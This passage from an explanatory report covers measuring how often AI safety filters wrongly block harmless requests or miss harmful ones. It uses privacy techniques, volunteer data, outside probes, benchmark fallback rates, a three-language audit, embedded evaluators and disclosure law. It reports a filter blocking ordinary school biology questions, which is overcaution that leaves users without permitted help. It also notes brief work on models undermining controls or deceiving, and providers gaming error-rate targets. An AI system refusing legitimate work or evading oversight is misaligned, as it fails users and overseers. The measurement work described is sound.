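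Liu and colleagues apply central noise to summaries like Clio's. Their system adds it to the cluster centres, the cluster sizes and the counts of keywords from a fixed list. An AI model then writes each summary from the surviving keywords alone. The system skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold, which protects people with unusual conversations but also hides rare misuse. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) takes a similar approach, using a language model only to put already protected statistics into words.

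### Grading without handing over the text

Another option is to run the grader where the data already is. With confidential computing, a processor keeps data encrypted in memory, so even the machine's operator can't read it. Remote attestation lets customers verify which program is running, so they could check that a grading program returns only counts. Tetali, who leads work on private infrastructure at OpenAI, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such hardware can support strong safeguards without routine human access, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

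Customers' own experts could remove the false positives that make AI graders so unreliable for measuring how many harmful conversations a filter misses. In the earlier example, the grader marks about 10,080 unflagged conversations as harmful, but only 90 of them are. If 100 organizations share the traffic equally, each has about 100 conversations to check, which takes less than three and a half hours at two minutes each.

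A typical organization would find one miss and learn almost nothing about recall, but the provider could add up the results, much as Sentinel's coordinating centre does for drugs. Each organization could first add noise at *ε* = 1 to its count. The total of 90 misses would then have a margin of error of about 28, which would put the upper limit on recall between 88% and 94%. The noise is tolerable because only 100 organizations add it, rather than each of 10 million users.

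This seems to be the most promising way to measure misses in private business traffic. It works only if the organizations are willing to look for misuse by their own staff and report it honestly. A contract could require them to do this, but a provider could hardly verify that they had.

### Asking for volunteers

Providers could instead ask users for permission to read their conversations. As with complaints, the people who agree differ from those who refuse.

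Suppose 20% of harmless users and 2% of harmful ones agree to share their conversations. The provider would get about 2 million conversations, only 20 of them harmful, so prevalence would appear to be a tenth of its true value. If the filter had flagged 18 of the 20, the recall estimate would range from about 70% to 97%. This range holds only if attackers who volunteer are as easy to catch as those who don't.

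Volunteers are more useful for measuring wrongful blocks, but people with confidential work would often refuse. If half the example's wrongful blocks fell on a small group of such people, and only 5% of them agreed, the false positive rate would appear to be 0.06% instead of 0.1%.

Volunteered conversations can also cover different subjects from those in ordinary use. WildChat's users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to a chatbot. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat had many requests for image-generation prompts, which were not among the main uses of Claude.ai.

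### What the law allows

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a provider that keeps conversations needs a lawful ground and a specific purpose, may use only the data that purpose requires, and must delete or anonymise the data once it no longer needs them. The regulation sets no fixed number of days. For safety work, the lawful ground would often be "legitimate interests", which the provider must weigh against users' rights. The regulation's preamble gives fraud prevention and network security as examples.

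A provider would therefore have to justify both 30 days of storage and an audit of 1.2 million conversations. Help Net Security observes that Anthropic argues for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" but not for 30 days in particular. A regulator could also ask whether a smaller sample, weighted towards risky conversations, would be enough.

Random samples raise a further difficulty because some conversations will reveal people's health, religion, politics or sex life. The GDPR prohibits processing such data unless an additional condition applies, such as explicit consent, and a legitimate interest isn't one. It also restricts the use of data about criminal offences, which might include a grader's verdict that someone was planning a crime.

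For business customers, the provider is often a "processor", meaning it handles personal data on the customer's instructions. Anthropic describes its role on its API this way. To use the conversations to measure its filter, the provider would need either a contract that covers that work or its own legal justification.

The GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous statistics, so a provider can delete the text and keep the four counts from the audit, but without the text it can't regrade the sample under a new policy.

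Other laws can force companies to keep data. In 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never stored their data. US law also requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for manual review even under zero data retention.

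### Encrypted services and models on users' own machines

Some measurement is possible even when conversations are encrypted. If a chatbot decrypts messages only inside secure hardware, a filter can run there too and report how many flags it raises. But if the operator has promised that no text will leave the hardware, nobody can check whether the flags were right unless users choose to share their conversations.

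When a model runs on the user's own computer, the developer may not even know how often it is used. The developer might know how many people downloaded the model, but not how much each of them uses it. Users who control the software can also remove the filter. The developer can test the filter in its laboratory or ask users to send reports, but people who removed the filter to do harm are the least likely to send any.

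## What can outsiders find out?

Anyone with an ordinary account can send a filter harmless questions and count how many it blocks. Testers don't have to read anyone else's conversations, and they don't need graders because they already know the questions are harmless. But the testers choose the questions, so the mix may not resemble real use.

### A probe with 120 exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a June 2026 test of this kind. The testers took the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exams. They sent each question to Fable 5 in a separate run of Claude Code, then sent the same questions to Opus 4.8 as a control.

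Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all of them, so the test software probably didn't cause the blocks. The 95% intervals in the table treat the questions as a random sample of each subject.

| Subject | Blocked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 80–100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 48–89% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 36–80% |
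| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 30–75% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0–20% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0–8% |
| All subjects | 43 of 120 | 28–45% |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The evidence that the filter blocked most elementary biology is consistent with Anthropic's launch announcement. It is also much stronger than the evidence that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, which the study emphasizes. With 15 questions in each subject, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

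The probe may have missed some flags. It counted error messages, but according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code sent flagged prompts to Opus 4.8 automatically and recorded the switch in a separate log event. If that happened to any of the other 77 questions, the probe could have counted them as answered by Fable 5.

### Why 36% is not the rate in real use

The 36% gives each of the eight subjects equal weight. To estimate the rate that users experience, a tester has to weight each subject by its share of what people really ask:

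overall block rate = Σ (share of questions in the subject × block rate in the subject)

Suppose 1% of users' questions resemble high-school biology, 0.5% college chemistry, 0.5% college medicine, and the other 98% the three subjects with no blocks. The overall block rate would be 1.6%. It would be 92% on a biology tutoring service where 80% of questions resembled high-school biology and 20% college chemistry.

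Even with the right weights, the probe couldn't give a precise rate for general use. Its 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics are consistent with a block rate of up to 8%, and these subjects represent 98% of use in the first case, so the overall rate could be as high as about 9%. By the rule of three, the testers would need about 3,000 ordinary questions with no blocks to show that the rate on such questions was at most 0.1%, the false positive rate in the running example. They spent 75 of their 120 questions on subjects in or near the filter's target areas, which helps to find faults but makes it harder to estimate an average.

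### What benchmark testers counted

Companies that compare AI models run thousands of test questions through each new release, so they also find out how often a filter interferes. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Fable 5 on ten tests before its launch, with fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. On one of the ten tests, GDPval-AA, which covers real-world work tasks, the rate was only 2%.

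*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two sets of scores published by a second testing firm, Vals AI. One set counted the answers that Opus 4.8 gave after the filter flagged a question, and the other treated every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, the first score was 93.18% and the second was 55.56%. The 37.6-point difference comes from questions that the filter flagged and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the filter must have flagged at least 37.6% of the questions. On the firm's overall index, the two scores differed by only 0.22 points.

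| Test of Fable 5 | Material | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | real-world work tasks | 2% |
| Artificial Analysis' full index | ten tests combined | about 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | difficult exam questions | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | long tasks for agents | about 35% |
| The 120-question probe | school and college exams | 36% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | at least 38% |

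Anthropic's own figure was under 5% of sessions. The results in the table don't contradict it, because none of the testers drew questions from ordinary use.

The 35% diverted share for Agents' Last Exam is uncertain because it doesn't match the reported pass rates. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks the filter diverted to Opus 4.8. If 35% of tasks were diverted, the combined pass rate would be 21.0%, but the reported rate was 22.0%. A rate of 22.0% would fit a diverted share of about 15%, so the percentages may refer to different sets of tasks.

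Changes in units make it hard to follow a filter over time. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that the fallback models had produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens, the small pieces of text that providers use to measure length. This can't be compared directly with June's 8%, which was a share of tasks. If a diverted task used about half as many tokens as an ordinary one, 4% of tokens would correspond to about 8% of tasks, and the filter would not have improved on these tests. The testers could settle this by publishing both token and task counts.

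### An audit in three languages

When a company sells a filter as a separate product, outsiders can measure misses as well as wrongful blocks. Tuteliq Detect, which Tuzhykov audited in October 2026, returns a verdict on any text a customer sends. The harmful test messages contained signs of fraud or bullying but no working instructions, so writing them was not dangerous. The audit also covered Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian for which few tests exist.

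| Language | False positive rate (95% interval) | Recall (95% interval) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.3% (0.7–2.4%) | 89% (86–91%) | 1,410 |
| Ukrainian | 4.3% (2.1–8.7%) | 93% (88–96%) | 337 |
| Surzhyk | 0% (0–7.6%) | 98% (89–100%) | 95 |

The vendor lists Ukrainian as a language still in testing, yet the service missed no more harm in Ukrainian than in English. The higher false positive rate in Ukrainian comes from seven messages, all harmless rewrites of harmful messages that kept most of the original words. On Ukrainian translations of English cases, the false positive rate was only 0.8%, so the wording of the Ukrainian rewrites may explain more of the difference than the language does.

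The audit was less independent than the 120-question probe. Tuteliq hired the software firm that paid for the study, and also supplied free access and its own testing program. Tuzhykov received no money from Tuteliq, which saw the manuscript only to correct factual errors. Other researchers can request the test messages, but the service's decisions on them are confidential, so researchers can't check them without rerunning the test.

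### Watching for silent changes

Anthropic can retune Fable 5's filter without changing the model's name. An outsider can detect such changes by sending the same questions every week and noting which ones change from blocked to answered or the reverse. Reusing the same questions makes small changes easier to see.

Some decisions change by chance. Tuzhykov ran all 2,332 cases three times on one release, and about 2% of the verdicts changed between the second and third runs. At that rate, two or three of the 120 exam questions would change from one week to the next without any retuning. If chance changes are equally likely in either direction, at least six questions have to change the same way for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level, even if none change the other way.

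The probe of Fable 5 could therefore detect a large change but not a small one. If the 85% fall in biology fallbacks that Anthropic announced in August applied to the probe's 15 biology questions, about 13 would change from blocked to answered. If the filter became only 10% less likely to block each of the 43 questions, about four would change, which could be chance. More questions near the filter's threshold would make the probe more sensitive, because a small adjustment to the filter changes whether it blocks them. A tester who checks every week should also expect up to two or three false alarms a year and repeat the test before announcing a change.

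Tuzhykov's audit happened to catch a change of this kind. A new release appeared the day after the main runs, with the same underlying model but different software around it. Across 443 cases with identical requests to the service, the new release flagged 18 harmful messages that the old one had missed, and missed two that the old one had flagged. Between two runs on the old release, two harmful messages had gained a flag and four had lost one. Recall on these cases rose from 90.0% to 97.3% with the new release. Someone watching only for a new model would have missed the change, but it could be detected because Tuteliq gives every release its own identifier. AI providers could do the same for their filters at almost no cost.

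Fixed questions lose their value if the provider learns what they are. The provider could tune the filter to let those questions through, or do so by accident if the questions ended up in its training data. Testers can keep half the questions secret and check whether the results on both halves change together.

### Why misses are harder to measure from outside

To measure recall on weapons or cyberattacks, a tester has to send harmful requests, about 138 of them for a margin of error of five percentage points, based on the earlier calculation for planted requests. An ordinary account that sent them would look like an attacker's, and the provider might ban it before the test was complete. The tester would also need expert knowledge to judge whether the answers were dangerous, and couldn't safely publish the requests for others to check.

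The main model may refuse a harmful request that the filter missed, and an outside tester may not be able to tell which system refused it. Suppose the filter flags 90 of 100 harmful requests and the main model refuses eight of the other ten. Together they stop 98%, which the tester could easily mistake for the filter's recall of 90%. Both figures are useful, but only the provider can reliably separate them.

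The measured recall would apply only to the kinds of attack on the tester's list, as with a provider's planted requests. Outsiders also can't use real traffic to make that list more realistic. This matters less for wrongful blocks, since harmless questions are easy to collect and their writers have no reason to disguise them.

### Conversations that users hand over

Outsiders can make their tests more realistic by using prompts from real conversations. For example, they could draw a few thousand harmless prompts at random from WildChat and send them to a model through a paid account. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that public datasets lean towards casual use. Another drawback is that Cunningham and colleagues set two of Anthropic's filters to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, so testing those filters on it would mostly reproduce the company's target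 rate.

Researchers can also collect new conversations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs a service called AI Cohort. According to METR's *Privacy Notice*, the service offers free use of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, in exchange for data on how people use it. This data could supply current questions for a probe, but researchers would still have to send them to a commercial provider to see how its filter responds. People who use a free model may also ask different questions from professionals who pay for the best one.

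A browser panel would also record the filter's decisions. Volunteers install an extension that saves their chats, including any fallback notices. If 1,000 users of the service in the example each contributed 20 conversations, and wrongful blocks were spread at random, the panel would record about 20 wrongful blocks. That would put the false positive rate between about 0.06% and 0.15%.

If all the wrongful blocks instead fell on 500 virologists among 500,000 users, the panel would include one virologist on average. More than a third of such panels would include none and would report no wrongful blocks. People with confidential work are also unlikely to volunteer, and an extension doesn't record use through the API or the command line, where long agent sessions are common. Attackers are unlikely to join, so the panel would reveal almost nothing about misses.

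A cluster of similar reports on an issue tracker, a public list where developers report software faults, can show when a filter changed and which task it interrupted, because a good report includes the date, the software version and the exact error message. But most of the people who file these reports are programmers, and like other complaints, the reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they don't include the total number of requests.

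In August 2026, Anthropic described a pilot that comes closer to solving the denominator problem. Three outside research groups designed their own studies, and Anthropic ran them on real usage and returned aggregate data. An outside group could use the same arrangement to measure how often the filter fires on each topic. The data would come from real traffic instead of exams or volunteers, but the group would have to trust that Anthropic had counted correctly.

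### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, some outsiders have worked inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of METR's access. Its six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

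Redaction can remove much of the evidence from an outside assessment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories in the news report.

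An earlier review suggests that how much a company redacts depends less on its formal rights than on what the evaluators have seen. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole publication, but Anthropic made no redactions, perhaps because the reviewers had read only its internal risk report. When evaluators see more secrets, the company may want to remove more from what they write. A filter's error rates would probably be redacted less than METR's evidence was, because publishing four counts and a sample size reveals no customer's text and little about how to build a model.

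OpenAI followed in November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which introduced four evaluators:

- Apollo Research studies whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and plans a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
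- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reviews OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, helps OpenAI's researchers monitor training.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the company's pilot with Transluce as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six weeks of access are not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on each request for more access, and may ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it will disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and the safety committee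 of OpenAI's board will receive the unredacted findings.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's statement that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned during an audit that some traffic bypassed a filter, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records itself or wait for OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined to confirm the gap, Apollo could still say that it had declined.

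None of these arrangements seems to let outsiders sample unflagged customer traffic. OpenAI's list of resources includes model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, but not customers' conversations. Transluce will read transcripts from training and evaluation runs. Even employee-like access at Anthropic would probably not be enough, because the company's own employees can't read stored conversations by default.

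Embedded evaluators could look for unfiltered traffic without reading private text by comparing usage totals with the filter's log. They could also inspect the code that draws the provider's audit sample to confirm that every conversation had a known chance of selection. To estimate how much the filter misses, they would need permission to read a sample or run a grading program on the logs, and they would need as large a sample as the provider would.

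### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply, including by continuing to monitor a model after release, for instance through user feedback, bug bounties and access for outside evaluators.

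None of these laws appears to require a provider to publish its filter's false positive or false negative rate, although EU law requires online platforms to report error rates for their automated moderation. Incident reports won't reveal these rates either. California's definition of a critical incident mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, so it would exclude wrongful blocks and missed requests that led to ordinary fraud. The provider in the example could miss 100 harmful conversations and wrongly block 10,000 harmless ones and have no incidents to report.

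The Illinois audits could reveal more if they cover claims about filters. An auditor could then make the same checks as an embedded evaluator, but the company would be legally required to comply with the auditor's requests.

### Should providers have to publish error rates?

The main reason to require figures is that providers now choose what to publish and can leave out misses, as Anthropic did in August. A legal duty would also cover providers with poor results, which have the least reason to volunteer figures. Outsiders could partly check figures for wrongful blocks with probes like the 120-question test.

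Critics can object that publishing a filter's performance figures would help attackers. A single recall figure for the whole filter gives them little help, but a breakdown is more dangerous. An attacker who learned that a filter caught 98% of plainly worded requests but 60% of disguised ones would know to disguise theirs. Providers could give such breakdowns to a regulator in confidence and publish only the overall figures.

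Gaming is a more serious problem, especially if the law sets a target as well as requiring disclosure. If a law capped the false positive rate at 0.05%, the provider in the example could comply by raising its filter's threshold until wrongful blocks fell from 10,000 to 5,000, even if misses rose from 100 to 200. A random audit of 10,000 unflagged conversations would find no misses about 90% of the time before the change and 82% of the time after it, so it would rarely reveal the increase. Wrongful blocks are much easier to measure than misses, so a cap on them would push providers towards filters that miss more.

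A provider that had to meet a recall target might flag far more conversations, choose an audit sample full of obvious cases, or narrow its policy so that some misses no longer counted. Providers would have less to gain from these tactics if they disclosed recall without a target, though customers and journalists would still rank them by the published numbers.

A disclosure rule could reduce the damage by requiring an uncertainty range for each rate, along with the counts, policy and sampling method behind it. A provider that had read only 10,000 unflagged conversations and found no misses would then have to report that its recall could be as low as 23%, and it would have to read more conversations to report a higher lower limit.
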